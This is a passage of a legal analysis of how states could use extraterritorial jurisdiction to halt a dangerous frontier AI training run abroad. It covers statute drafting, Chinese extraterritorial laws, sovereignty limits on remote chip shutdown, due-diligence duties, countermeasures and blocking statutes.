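State A could write its prohibition in three ways:

1. "It is an offence to carry out, direct, fund or knowingly assist a training run above the stated level."
2. "No person may carry out, direct, fund or knowingly assist such a run."
3. The same prohibition, followed by: "This prohibition applies outside State A to its nationals, to companies formed in or controlled from State A, and to anyone who knowingly takes part in a run that a person directs from State A."

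| Who is covered? | Draft 1: no mention of place | Draft 2: "no person" | Draft 3: named links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 employees in State A | Yes, if they direct or assist the run | The same | Yes, if they direct or assist the run |
| The 90 nationals abroad | No | No | Yes |
| The 180 foreigners, if they work in State C | No | No | Only if they know that somebody directs the run from State A |
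| The company, while the 30 direct the run | Yes, for what they do on its behalf | The same | Yes |
| The company, after the 30 have left | No | No | Only if people in State A still control it |
| An unrelated foreign lab in State C | No | No | No |

The first two drafts have the same effect, although the second sounds broader. The company could easily escape either one by moving its 30 employees.

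A law that applies to "any person, inside or outside State A" would overcome the presumption and cover even the unrelated lab. But State A would have no ground of jurisdiction over many of those people, except perhaps the contested arguments about effects and protection. Congress used similar words in its ban on private atomic weapons, but added a list of links that bring an offence within American jurisdiction, such as the offender's nationality. Some American appeals courts also require a sufficient link between a foreign defendant and the United States for a trial to be fair under the constitution. If the statute names the links, prosecutors know what they must prove.

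The third draft's safest claim is over nationals. Its claim over foreigners who work on a run directed from State A rests on the rule that a state may prosecute a whole offence if one element occurs on its territory. A court might find that harsh for a technician who follows a few instructions from abroad, so State A could limit the clause to people who help to manage the run. The claim over controlled companies is the weakest, because other states object when a government regulates a foreign company through its owners. Under the 1991 employment model, State A would instead hold a domestic parent company responsible for the foreign company's training. That works only if such a parent exists, and the developer in the example project may have moved its whole corporate group abroad.

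State A should also provide that if a court strikes down one of these links, the others remain in force. Otherwise the developer could use the dispute over corporate control to attack the much stronger claim over nationals.

### A defence for people whom foreign law compels

State C might respond by ordering the developer to finish the run. An engineer there could then face prison in State A for continuing the run or in State C for stopping it. State A could address this conflict by copying the foreign-law exception from 1991.

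The exception would apply only if State C's law *required* the training. In *Hartford Fire*, the London reinsurers argued that British law allowed what they had done. The Supreme Court saw no conflict, because the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not doing it. If State C only permits the training, a developer can likewise obey both laws by not training.

Even so, a short exception can excuse more than its drafters expect. The American law against age discrimination has an exception much like Title VII's. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied it to Radio Free Europe, an American broadcaster in Munich that had made employees retire at 65. The retirement rule came from the broadcaster's agreement with its unions rather than from a German statute, but the court held that breaking the agreement would have violated German law. A developer could try to qualify for a similar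 exception by signing a contract in State C that obliged it to complete the run.

The exception also does much more harm in a halt law than in employment law. If a foreign government uses the exception in Title VII, some employees lose their protection against discrimination. If State C uses it in a halt law, the dangerous run goes ahead, and every other developer learns that it can ask its host state for an order.

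A narrower defence would lessen that drawback. State A could accept it only from individuals who faced a serious penalty for stopping, and only for the work that the foreign order required. It could refuse the defence to anyone who had asked for the order, and require people to report the order to State A when they safely could. The company would get no defence, since it chose to train in State C, though a court might reduce its fine if it had not expected the order.

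State A would also need to decide who interprets State C's law. When American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required the price-fixing. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges should give such a statement respectful consideration but do not have to accept it. A halt law could adopt the same rule, though the rule would not help much against a host state that passed a real law and enforced it.

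### What a compute threshold misses

All three drafts depend on a "stated level" of training. Setting that level as a number of operations suits a law that applies abroad, because an engineer in State C can tell before a run starts whether it will exceed the limit. But a fixed limit goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, well under the Sanders and Casar bill's limit of 10^25.

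The bill's list of precursor traits is meant to catch dangerous systems whatever their size, but nobody can be sure which abilities a model will have until it has been at least partly trained. An engineer may therefore learn that she has broken the law only after testing the model. Reason also points out that the sponsors have described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, both listed traits. By that description, the ban would cover systems that companies already sell.

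State A could use the two tests at different stages. Runs above a set number of operations would need permission before they start, and officials could lower that threshold as training became more efficient, with notice to people abroad. A test for dangerous abilities would apply during the run, and anyone within the law's reach would have to stop once they knew that the model had failed it. The engineer would then have a clear rule on the first day and, afterwards, a duty that depends on what she knows. State A would still need somebody inside the project to report the test results, since its own inspectors can't enter the data centre in State C.

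## Chinese laws that claim reach over conduct abroad

Chinese legislators now often state in a law's text that it covers people outside the country, as they have in several statutes passed since 2020. Chinese judges therefore rarely have to guess whether a law applies abroad. But these provisions are short, and most describe the harm to be punished without naming the link to China that a prosecutor has to prove.

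These laws deal with data, networks and exports, all of which a training run may involve, but China did not write any of them to halt AI training.

| Law | Who or what it covers abroad | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 2 | Data handling that harms China's security, its public interest, or its citizens and organisations | Protective principle and effects, with some passive personality |
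| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 3 | Use of data on people in China, in order to serve them or analyse their behaviour | Effects |
| Export Control Law, Article 2 | Chinese citizens and companies that supply controlled items to foreigners | Nationality |
| Export Control Law, Article 44 | Anyone whose breach endangers China's security or obstructs its international obligations | Mainly the protective principle |
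| Export Control Law, Article 45 | Re-export of controlled items | Origin of the item |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 77 | Activities that endanger China's cybersecurity | Protective principle or effects |
| Dual-use export regulation, Article 49 | Chinese items, and foreign items made with them or with Chinese technology | Origin of the item |

### What the clauses require

The Data Security Law has the broadest wording. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), "data handling" includes collecting, storing, using and processing data, so training a model almost certainly counts. But Article 2 applies to foreigners only when their data handling "harms" one of the listed interests, and it doesn't mention risk. It also sets no penalty for them, so officials would have to find one elsewhere in Chinese law.

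The Personal Information Protection Law is narrower and easier to defend. According to China Briefing's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), it covers foreign companies that process information about people in China to offer them products or services, or to analyse and evaluate their behaviour. Conflict of Laws' *Extraterritorial application of Chinese Personal Information Protection Law* classes this as an effects rule. It also works much like a market-access condition, since a company can mostly avoid it by neither serving people in China nor analysing their behaviour.

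The Export Control Law claims reach over conduct abroad on several grounds. Its definition of export control, in China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), includes supply by a Chinese citizen or company to a foreigner, and doesn't say that the supply has to start in China. Under Article 16, the end user of a controlled item must promise not to transfer it or change its use without official consent. Article 44 punishes people abroad who violate the law's rules, and it applies fairly clearly to a foreign buyer who breaks that promise. It's less clear how Article 44 applies to a foreigner who never made such a promise, because he can violate the rules only if they already imposed a duty on him. Article 45 applies the law to re-exports, but China Daily's text doesn't define the term.

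The Cybersecurity Law's clause on foreigners used to cover attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and telecoms networks. Since January 2026 it has covered any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). If the consequences are severe, the police ministry and other departments may freeze the offender's assets. The same amendments added an article on AI, which provides for research support and better risk monitoring. That article gives officials no power over foreign labs, since Article 2 generally limits the law to networks in China.

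The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the regulation on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, in 2024. Under Article 49 in CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), the commerce ministry "may require" people abroad to follow the regulation when they pass on Chinese items or foreign-made items with Chinese content or technology. The ministry therefore has to invoke this power item by item.

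### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

It did so for foreign-made goods on 9 October 2025. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and in some of the materials that coat chips during manufacture, and China refines most of the world's supply. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) sets out a licence requirement for foreign companies that export any of the following from one foreign country to another:

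- listed magnets, coating materials and parts made abroad, if Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of their value
- listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets
- listed items that originally came from China.

A foreign-made motor worth $200 would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained 20 cents' worth of the listed metals, or 0.1% of its value. The usual American threshold is 25%, which would be $50. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) calls these China's first extraterritorial controls on foreign-made goods. The notice, issued ten days after the United States issued its own 50 percent rule, also covered subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company.

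Under the notice, the ministry would review applications case by case if the goods' end use was advanced chips or research on AI "with potential military uses". Almost any frontier model has such uses, so a company shipping parts to a foreign lab might have had to explain the lab's plans to the ministry. A lab that already had its equipment could have kept training.

The controls on foreign-made goods never took effect. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them on 7 November as part of its trade truce with the United States. Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the end of the suspension. The rule on goods of Chinese origin had taken effect immediately, so it applied for about four weeks before the suspension.

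On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, when the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule also ends. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal. Global Trade Alert's *China* lists the controls as due to start on 11 January 2027. China has postponed them twice but has not withdrawn them.

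An older, less famous claim is still partly in force. In December 2024 the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to American military users. Under the same notice, people in any country are liable if they break its rules by passing Chinese-origin items to Americans, according to the text in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026). China has suspended the notice's section on gallium and other materials until 27 January 2027, but the military ban remains, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. A German dealer who sold controlled Chinese gallium to the US Army would therefore still be breaking Chinese law.

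### An "appropriate connection" to China

In April 2026 the State Council added a general claim of jurisdiction to these separate ones, in Article 4 of Decree 835, which is mostly about countering other countries' laws. In the version given by Sinocism's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), the government may exercise jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to China, under Chinese law, under treaties, or on the basis of reciprocity. If another state claims jurisdiction over the same conduct, the two "may" settle the matter through a treaty or consultations. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, warns in *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026) that companies could be subject to conflicting rules from the two states.

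The decree doesn't define an appropriate connection, and lawyers disagree about how much Article 4 changes. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, writing in CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), read it as affirming China's authority to exercise justified jurisdiction and find the basis for countermeasures elsewhere in the decree. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), by a team of Shanghai lawyers, describes a move from defensive blocking to "an active jurisdictional stance", with a standard loose enough to cover companies' offshore business decisions. Debevoise's *China's new blocking and supply chain regulations* (2026) says the article may signal that China intends to extend its blocking measures to conduct abroad.

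Since January 2024, Article 276 of China's Civil Procedure Law has let courts hear disputes that have "other appropriate connections" with China. Lin (2024), in *Other Appropriate Connections*, counts this among the most notable changes in the revised law. Zhang, in *论我国涉外民商事管辖权“其他适当联系”条款的适用*, argues that courts should use the clause only when no other ground for jurisdiction is available, and should look for a real and reasonable link. By contrast, Liu, in *我国反制裁追偿诉讼制度面临的挑战与应对*, had welcomed the draft clause as a protective and "competitive" tool that could help Chinese companies sue over losses from foreign sanctions.

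Zhang's version comes close to the genuine connection that customary law requires. But she is writing about private lawsuits, and a ministry doesn't have to be as careful as she wants judges to be. The Global Law Office reading seems the best supported for claims under Chinese law, because officials would still need another law that forbids the conduct. The reference to reciprocity is more worrying because it could let China copy a foreign claim without first enacting a law of its own, even though another state's overreach doesn't create a link between China and the person China wants to regulate.

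### Three foreign labs

Suppose a Canadian lab trains a model on social media posts and medical records collected in China. The Personal Information Protection Law plausibly applies if the lab plans to sell the model to people there. Jurisdiction is harder to claim if all its customers are elsewhere. The law also covers analysing the behaviour of people in China, but training a model to learn grammar from their posts arguably doesn't count. The Data Security Law applies to data processing abroad only if it causes harm.

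China's better claim is territorial, because somebody collected the records in China and sent them abroad. Article 31 of the Data Security Law regulates exports of "important data", and Article 46 allows fines of up to 1 million yuan, or 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in serious cases. A frontier lab could easily pay that, but officials can also suspend the business responsible, which would matter more to a lab with an office in Shanghai. Article 36 could also keep Canadian investigators from getting the records they need to prosecute the same lab, because it bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval.

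The second lab has Chinese founders and engineers, but it is a Malaysian company and trains its models in Malaysia. The Export Control Law could cover an engineer who gives the company controlled Chinese technology, perhaps even if she already lives in Kuala Lumpur. The law would apply only if the technology were on a control list or she knew, or was in a position to know, that it might endanger China's security. If the founders brought money from China, they may also be subject to the outbound investment regulations, in force since 1 July. Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026) introduces these regulations. The Manus case shows that Beijing can pursue a business after it has left China, but none of these rules forbids the founders from training a model.

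The dual-use regulation could obstruct American inspections of this lab. Article 38 bars Chinese citizens and companies from accepting a foreign government's visit or inspection related to export controls without the commerce ministry's consent. The lab is Malaysian, so it could probably accept an inspection, but a founder who is a Chinese citizen would take a risk by agreeing to let Americans count the chips.

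The third lab is in California, and Beijing regards its new model as a threat because the model is very good at finding flaws in software. If somebody uses it to break into Chinese networks, Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law clearly applies to that person. Whether it applies to the lab depends on the word "endanger", which is looser than "harm" and could cover a risk. An asset freeze requires severe consequences, and training alone hasn't caused any. Because the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks running and their data safe, it should not cover a model that only answers questions about Chinese politics.

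China would probably have to rely on the protective principle and, like State E, would have trouble showing that the lab directed anything against it. The mainland's general criminal code is narrower than Article 38 of Hong Kong's security law. The code covers foreigners who commit serious crimes against China from abroad, but exempts acts that are legal where they happen, as the training would be in California.

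There is no public record of China using any of these clauses against AI training abroad. China has occasionally applied the Personal Information Protection Law to foreign companies. In 2023, for example, a Guangzhou court ruled against a French hotel group that had shared a Chinese guest's data too widely. The Manus order is the closest case involving AI, but it was based on investment law and concerned a sale. CMS's *State Council Decree 835 countering unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures in practice* describes officials using the decree defensively, against EU investigations into foreign subsidies.

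### Copying what China condemns

Chinese officials have long complained about American "long-arm jurisdiction", but they defend their own controls as ordinary practice. The commerce ministry, for example, said of the rare-earth notice that controlling dual-use goods is common internationally (quoted in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce*).

Chinese scholars also defend such laws as a response to foreign ones. Liao, in *国内法域外适用及其应对*, points out that a Chinese company hit by an American rule has few good remedies, because American lawsuits are slow, expensive and usually unsuccessful, and international law often has no clear rule. He concludes that, in the long run, a state can check foreign claims effectively by improving its own system for applying law abroad. Han, in *美国法域外适用的司法实践及中国应对*, likewise recommends assertive rules alongside defensive ones, though she wants Chinese courts to balance China's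 interests against those of other states. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 made this approach official policy to some extent. Lawyers quoted in CISTEC's *中国で成立した「中国対外関係法」について* (2023) praised the law both for opposing long-arm jurisdiction and for being the first statute to set out how Chinese law applies abroad.

China can be criticized for copying the American rules it condemns. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* finds that the scope of the October 2025 notice closely mirrors that of the American regulations. The Chinese threshold was also far lower. Under Article 6 of Decree 835, Chinese officials judge a foreign claim of jurisdiction partly by whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the state making the claim. China would struggle to argue that American technology in a chip is too weak a connection if it treats 20 cents' worth of metal in a motor as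 enough for its own jurisdiction.

Reciprocity is a reasonable justification for applying the notice to the United States, but a poor one for requiring a German motor factory to get a Chinese licence, since the factory had no part in American long-arm jurisdiction. International law lets a state respond to a wrong by withholding what it owes the wrongdoer, but that doesn't entitle it to regulate companies from third countries. China could have limited the notice to trade with the United States, as it did in 2024. Applying it worldwide weakened China's objection to American rules that also apply worldwide.

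### The AI law China has not passed

China still had no general AI law in late 2026. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025 and promised only to keep working on AI legislation. Officials rely on narrower rules instead. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research that never reaches the public. If a foreign service violates the measures, officials can have it blocked, but they can't order its developer to stop training.

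A future law could go much further. Scholars led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in 2023 that would cover development abroad if it affects, or may affect, China's security, public interest or citizens. The words "may affect" would cover a training run that hasn't hurt anyone yet, which the Data Security Law does not clearly cover. They would also raise the dispute over whether a risk counts as an effect. If China wanted to stop its own engineers from training a model in Malaysia, a clause that applied to Chinese citizens abroad would be much easier to justify under international law.

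## What the host state's sovereignty forbids

State A's halt law may validly apply to the run in State C, but that doesn't entitle State A to stop the run there. Van Benthem and colleagues explain that a state can enforce its law in another state's territory only if that state consents or international law specifically authorizes the enforcement.

In May 1960 Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, near his home in Buenos Aires and flew him secretly to Israel. Argentina complained to the UN Security Council, mainly because the agents had used Israeli power on Argentine soil without permission. The Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. The two governments settled the matter that August, and an Israeli court convicted Eichmann the next year. If State A's agents kidnapped an engineer from the data centre, State C would have the same complaint, even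 if the halt law was valid.

### What needs State C's consent

| Measure by State A | Does it need State C's consent? |
|---|---|
| Fine the company, or seize its property in State A | No |
| Arrest an engineer who comes home | No |
| Order a company in State A to stop serving the developer | No |
| Inspect the data centre or question its staff there | Yes |
| Seize servers or arrest people in State C | Yes |
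| Make the chip designer disable the chips remotely | Disputed |
| Have officials break into the data centre's network and stop the run | Disputed, but probably yes |

The need for consent to inspections may be State A's biggest problem, because it can't easily prove a breach without counting chips or reading logs. American export officials have long had this problem in China, where they need the commerce ministry's cooperation to check how a buyer uses American goods. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, it would begin adding the buyer to a list of unverified companies. After another 60 days it could start moving the buyer to the Entity List. BIS didn't claim a right to enter anyone's premises, but a host government that refused a check would put the buyer's access to American goods at risk.

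State C could also consent in advance by treaty. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, police in one member state may obtain data stored in another if someone with lawful authority over the data voluntarily agrees. A similar treaty could let State A's inspectors read the data centre's logs.

### Sending a command from home

Suppose an official in State A types a command that stops the chips in State C. State A can hardly argue that this command takes effect only at home, even though the official never left, because it claims jurisdiction over the 30 employees on the basis that a command typed in State A takes effect in State C.

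States have objected to much milder acts. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge allowed the evidence, but in 2002 Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents.

A French operation is a better precedent for State A. In 2019 French police took over a server in France that criminals used to control a computer worm called Retadup. When an infected machine contacted the server, the server sent back an instruction that made the worm delete itself. The police cleaned more than 850,000 machines this way, most of them outside France, apparently without protest. However, the machines' owners presumably wanted the worm removed, whereas the developer and State C want the run to continue.

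State A would also need chips that obey such a command. The American Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering for its annual defence bill in November 2026, is mostly about location. The version that a House committee passed in March would let officials choose among several methods, including on-site audits and signals from the chip (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Nvidia privately told a congressman that tracking chips was feasible, although its trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

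The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that software for checking a chip's location could not slow the chip or switch it off. But the Chip Security Act, as proposed, would also have officials consider mechanisms that could do both, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Nvidia compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

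Host states may object before anyone uses such a switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chips.

### When a company sends the command

State A can avoid some of these problems by ordering a company to act. In 2013 American prosecutors got a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from their desks, so no American official would have had to enter Ireland or access a computer there. Microsoft refused to comply, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the statute behind the warrant didn't apply abroad. Congress changed the statute in 2018 to cover data that American providers control, wherever they store it.

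Van Benthem and colleagues find that investigators usually get foreign data through a company in their own country. They think an order to a particular company may well be an act of enforcement, but leave open when it counts as enforcement abroad.

If State A orders its own cloud company to stop serving the developer, the company switches off machines it runs, and State A can punish a refusal at home. State C may dislike the result, but nobody has entered a system without permission. The same is true if State A orders the 30 employees to stop the run while the developer still allows them access. If the developer has cancelled their access and an official makes one of them use an old password, the employee is breaking in on State A's behalf.

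The chip designer is in a weaker position than the cloud company because it has sold the 20,000 chips. Disabling them would interfere with someone else's property and might be a crime under State C's law. State A can't escape responsibility by having the designer send the command. Braverman said in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech she gave as Britain's attorney general, that a state is responsible for unlawful cyber operations it directs or controls, whoever carries them out. An order to disable particular chips on a particular night looks like State A's own operation, whereas a law on what all chip designers may sell is ordinary regulation.

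State A could try to replace the command with a refusal to supply. Suppose the chips need a new code from the designer every month. State A would then only have to forbid the designer to send the next code, much as it could forbid shipments of spare parts. State C could reply that the monthly code is just a slower kill switch. State A's argument would be stronger if State C had known about the code when it let the chips in.

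### Is sovereignty a rule in cyberspace?

Governments agree that sovereignty is a principle of international law, but they disagree about whether a state breaks the law merely by interfering with a computer on another state's soil, without also breaking a more specific rule such as the ban on using force. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups and applies them to AI infrastructure. France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access by a foreign state as a breach. Most Western states and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* on cyber operations require physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions for a breach. Britain doesn't accept a separate rule of sovereignty, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

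| View of sovereignty | Officials disable the chips | Officials stop the run but leave the chips working | Officials copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| There must be damage, lost functionality or interference with government | Breach | Arguable | Probably no breach |
| There is no separate rule | Breach only if coercive | Breach only if coercive | Probably no breach |

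The UK government told a UN expert group in 2021 that any prohibition must be clearly established in customary law or a treaty, and that the general idea of sovereignty doesn't create one. Braverman added that the law should leave room for the legitimate activity that crosses borders online millions of times a second. Kurosaki points out that the British view also protects the work of Britain's own intelligence agency. According to Lawfare, most states reject the British view.

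The British view helps State A less than it seems. The ban on police action abroad is much older than the dispute about cyberspace, and denying a general rule of sovereignty online does not obviously remove it. There is some doubt, because the Netherlands has said it isn't fully settled how sovereignty applies to cross-border police investigations. But if State A announces that it is stopping the run under its halt law, it is plainly trying to enforce that law in State C. It might have a better defence under the British view if its intelligence service stopped the run secretly, for reasons unrelated to the halt law.

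State A would also have to accept the same rule for its own data centres. Kurosaki warns that a state that keeps its freedom to enter foreign networks may have no clear legal complaint when another state steals its model weights or corrupts its training data.

### When pressure becomes coercion

Britain relies instead on the principle of non-intervention. The International Court of Justice explained this principle in 1986, after Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting Nicaraguan rebels. An intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its economic system.

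Braverman argued that coercion can include depriving a government of control over matters it is entitled to decide for itself, as well as forcing it to make a particular decision. Her examples include shutting down hospital computers and disrupting the networks a government needs to collect taxes. By this standard, stopping one commercial training run would probably not be coercive unless the same chips also ran State C's hospitals or electricity grid.

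Economic pressure usually isn't coercion in this sense. The United States ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo, and the Court found that none of this broke the customary rule. State A can therefore refuse to sell chips to State C or give visas to State C's officials, unless a treaty forbids it. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

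A 1970 UN declaration says that no state may use economic measures to force another to give up its sovereign rights, so economic pressure must have some limit, but states have not agreed where it lies. Freezing State C's central bank reserves until it closes the data centre would be much harder to defend than refusing to supply a training run that State A thinks is dangerous, because the freeze could cripple State C's whole economy.

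The halt law itself is rarely an intervention, because it regulates private people and doesn't force State C to change its own law.

### Laws made without the people they bind

A more basic objection to State A's law, which applies even if State A never enforces it, is that a people doesn't govern itself if a foreign government can write its laws, even good ones. The two human rights covenants of 1966 give all peoples a right to self-determination. This includes the people of existing states, though lawyers mostly associate the right with the end of colonial rule. If this objection is right, a genuine connection would not be enough, and State A would also have to show that the people it wants to bind took part in making the rule or had accepted it.

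On this view, State A may bind its 120 nationals if it gives those abroad full political rights. It may also punish foreigners for torture, because their own states have accepted the ban. But it may not bind the 180 foreigners on the team just because their work could affect State A or threaten its security. Import rules are generally acceptable, although a state with a very large market can use them to govern other countries in practice.

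This objection explains what is wrong with Hong Kong's warrant for Samuel Chu better than the genuine-connection test does. It is less convincing for a run that could kill people abroad, because the 50 million people in State E had no part in making State C's law either, and an accident in the run could kill them.

A supporter of the objection could answer that State C is not governing anyone in State E, because it doesn't tell people there what to do. I don't think that answer is enough. The objection rests on the idea that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master has power over him. People whose survival depends on another government's choice are in a fairly similar position.

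This suggests that the two states should decide together. It doesn't prove that State E may legislate for State C, because then the people of State C would be the ones without a vote. The objection's supporters also recommend negotiation as the main alternative, but it may take longer than the three months the run will take.

The objection overstates what current law forbids. If it were correct, much of the antitrust law that the United States, the EU and China apply to foreign companies would be unlawful, and states show little sign of accepting that.

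### State C's duty to prevent harm

State C has duties as well as rights over what happens in its territory. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The Court said that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

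In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice set out what the duty to prevent environmental harm requires. It is a duty of due diligence, so a state must use the means reasonably available to it but doesn't have to guarantee success. Applied to the example project, it would require State C to:

- pass rules for private developers and enforce them
- assess the danger before a risky run starts
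- notify and consult the states at risk, where this is needed to decide on precautions
- act on plausible signs of danger without waiting for scientific certainty.

The opinion's approach to risk helps State E considerably. The Court considers the probability and severity of harm together, and says the duty can arise before any harm occurs. A 0.1% chance of 50 million deaths therefore carries more weight here than under the effects principle, where State E struggled to show that the accident was foreseeable and directly linked to the run.

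However, the opinion is advisory and concerns the environment. For an accident that killed people but did not harm the environment, State E would have to rely on the more general duty from the Albanian case. The Court also had decades of climate science to draw on, whereas the 0.1% is only an estimate.

State C doesn't necessarily have to ban the run. It has probably done enough, even if an accident follows, if it has tested the developer's earlier models, inspected the data centre and consulted State E, but probably not if it attracted the developer by promising to ask no questions. The Court expects less of states with fewer resources, which might excuse a small country that can't test a frontier model itself, but would hardly excuse one that didn't ask for the developer's safety report.

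### Countermeasures against State C

If State C breaks this duty, State E may be able to take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally violate a state's obligations to another state, but is lawful because it responds to the other state's violation and aims to end it. For example, State E could suspend the landing rights it had promised State C's airlines until State C assesses the run.

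State E would first have to show that State C had already broken the duty, before any accident. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road along a river without assessing the environmental risk, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. State C could also be at fault for failing to assess the risk. It is less clear whether a state can break the wider duty to prevent harm before the harm occurs. The International Law Commission's articles of 2001 suggest that it can't, but the 2025 opinion treats a failure of diligence as unlawful in itself.

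State A may be in no more danger than any other country. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that the Court found that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole. If the same were true of AI, State A could demand that State C comply, but lawyers disagree about whether an uninjured state may also take countermeasures.

Countermeasures also have strict conditions. State E must normally ask State C to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not use force. Braverman noted that the response need not be of the same kind as the wrong. A command that paused the chips might therefore qualify as a countermeasure, even though it would be unlawful as enforcement of a halt law. A command that destroyed them almost certainly wouldn't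 qualify. If State E is mistaken about State C's breach, its own response is unlawful.

A countermeasure is directed at State C and doesn't make the training a crime, so State E can't use one to imprison an engineer who changes planes at its airport. The countermeasure must also end once State C meets its obligations. State A's jurisdiction over its nationals doesn't depend on any wrong by State C, so State A can prosecute them for working on the training run even if State C has supervised it perfectly.

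## Blocking statutes and the developer caught between two laws

State C can also protect the run by passing a blocking statute, a law that forbids people to obey specified foreign laws or lets them recover losses caused by those laws. The developer would then break State A's law by continuing the run and State C's law by stopping it.

### The parts of a blocking statute

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, in November 1996, after the United States passed laws to punish foreign companies for some kinds of business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Britain passed its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 mostly because of disputes over American antitrust cases, in which a successful claimant can collect three times its loss.

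| Part | EU Blocking Statute | UK act of 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on compliance | Automatic for the foreign laws in its annex | Only if a minister forbids compliance with a particular measure |
| Non-recognition of foreign judgments | Courts give no effect to judgments and official decisions based on those laws | Courts refuse to enforce awards of multiple damages, and competition judgments that a minister has specified |
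| Right to recover losses | From whoever caused them | From the winner of multiple damages, for the part above the actual loss |
| Permit to comply | From the European Commission, if disobeying the foreign law would cause serious damage | A minister can allow exceptions to the ban |
| Penalties | Each member state sets its own | A fine |

If an American court orders a British company to pay $30 million for a loss of $10 million, the company can sue in Britain for the other $20 million. That right would be of little help against a halt law, because the penalties are fines and prison. The EU's right to recover losses has a similar weakness, because fines go to a foreign government, and governments are immune from most such lawsuits.

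Neither law would protect the example project automatically. The EU's annex lists only American measures on Cuba and Iran, so a halt law would first have to be added. The Commission can add one, but the European Parliament and the Council get at least two months to object. When the US reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the Commission adopted its update to the annex on 6 June, and it took effect on 7 August. A three-month training run could be mostly finished in that time.

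A British minister can act faster, as one did within weeks in the 1982 pipeline dispute. The British act applies to foreign measures that control international trade, but it defines trade to include any business activity, so it would probably cover a halt law that threatened a data centre in Britain. A host state's courts may not need a blocking statute, since the Dutch judge in *Sensor* ordered delivery without one.

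### Bank Melli's telephone lines

Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. On 5 November 2018 the United States put the bank on its list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans may not do business. Eleven days later Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts with immediate effect. A Hamburg court ordered it to continue the service until the normal notice period ran out, so Telekom gave normal notice, without stating a reason. Telekom's parent company earned about half its turnover in the United States. The bank argued that Telekom was obeying the American sanctions, which the EU's blocking statute forbids.

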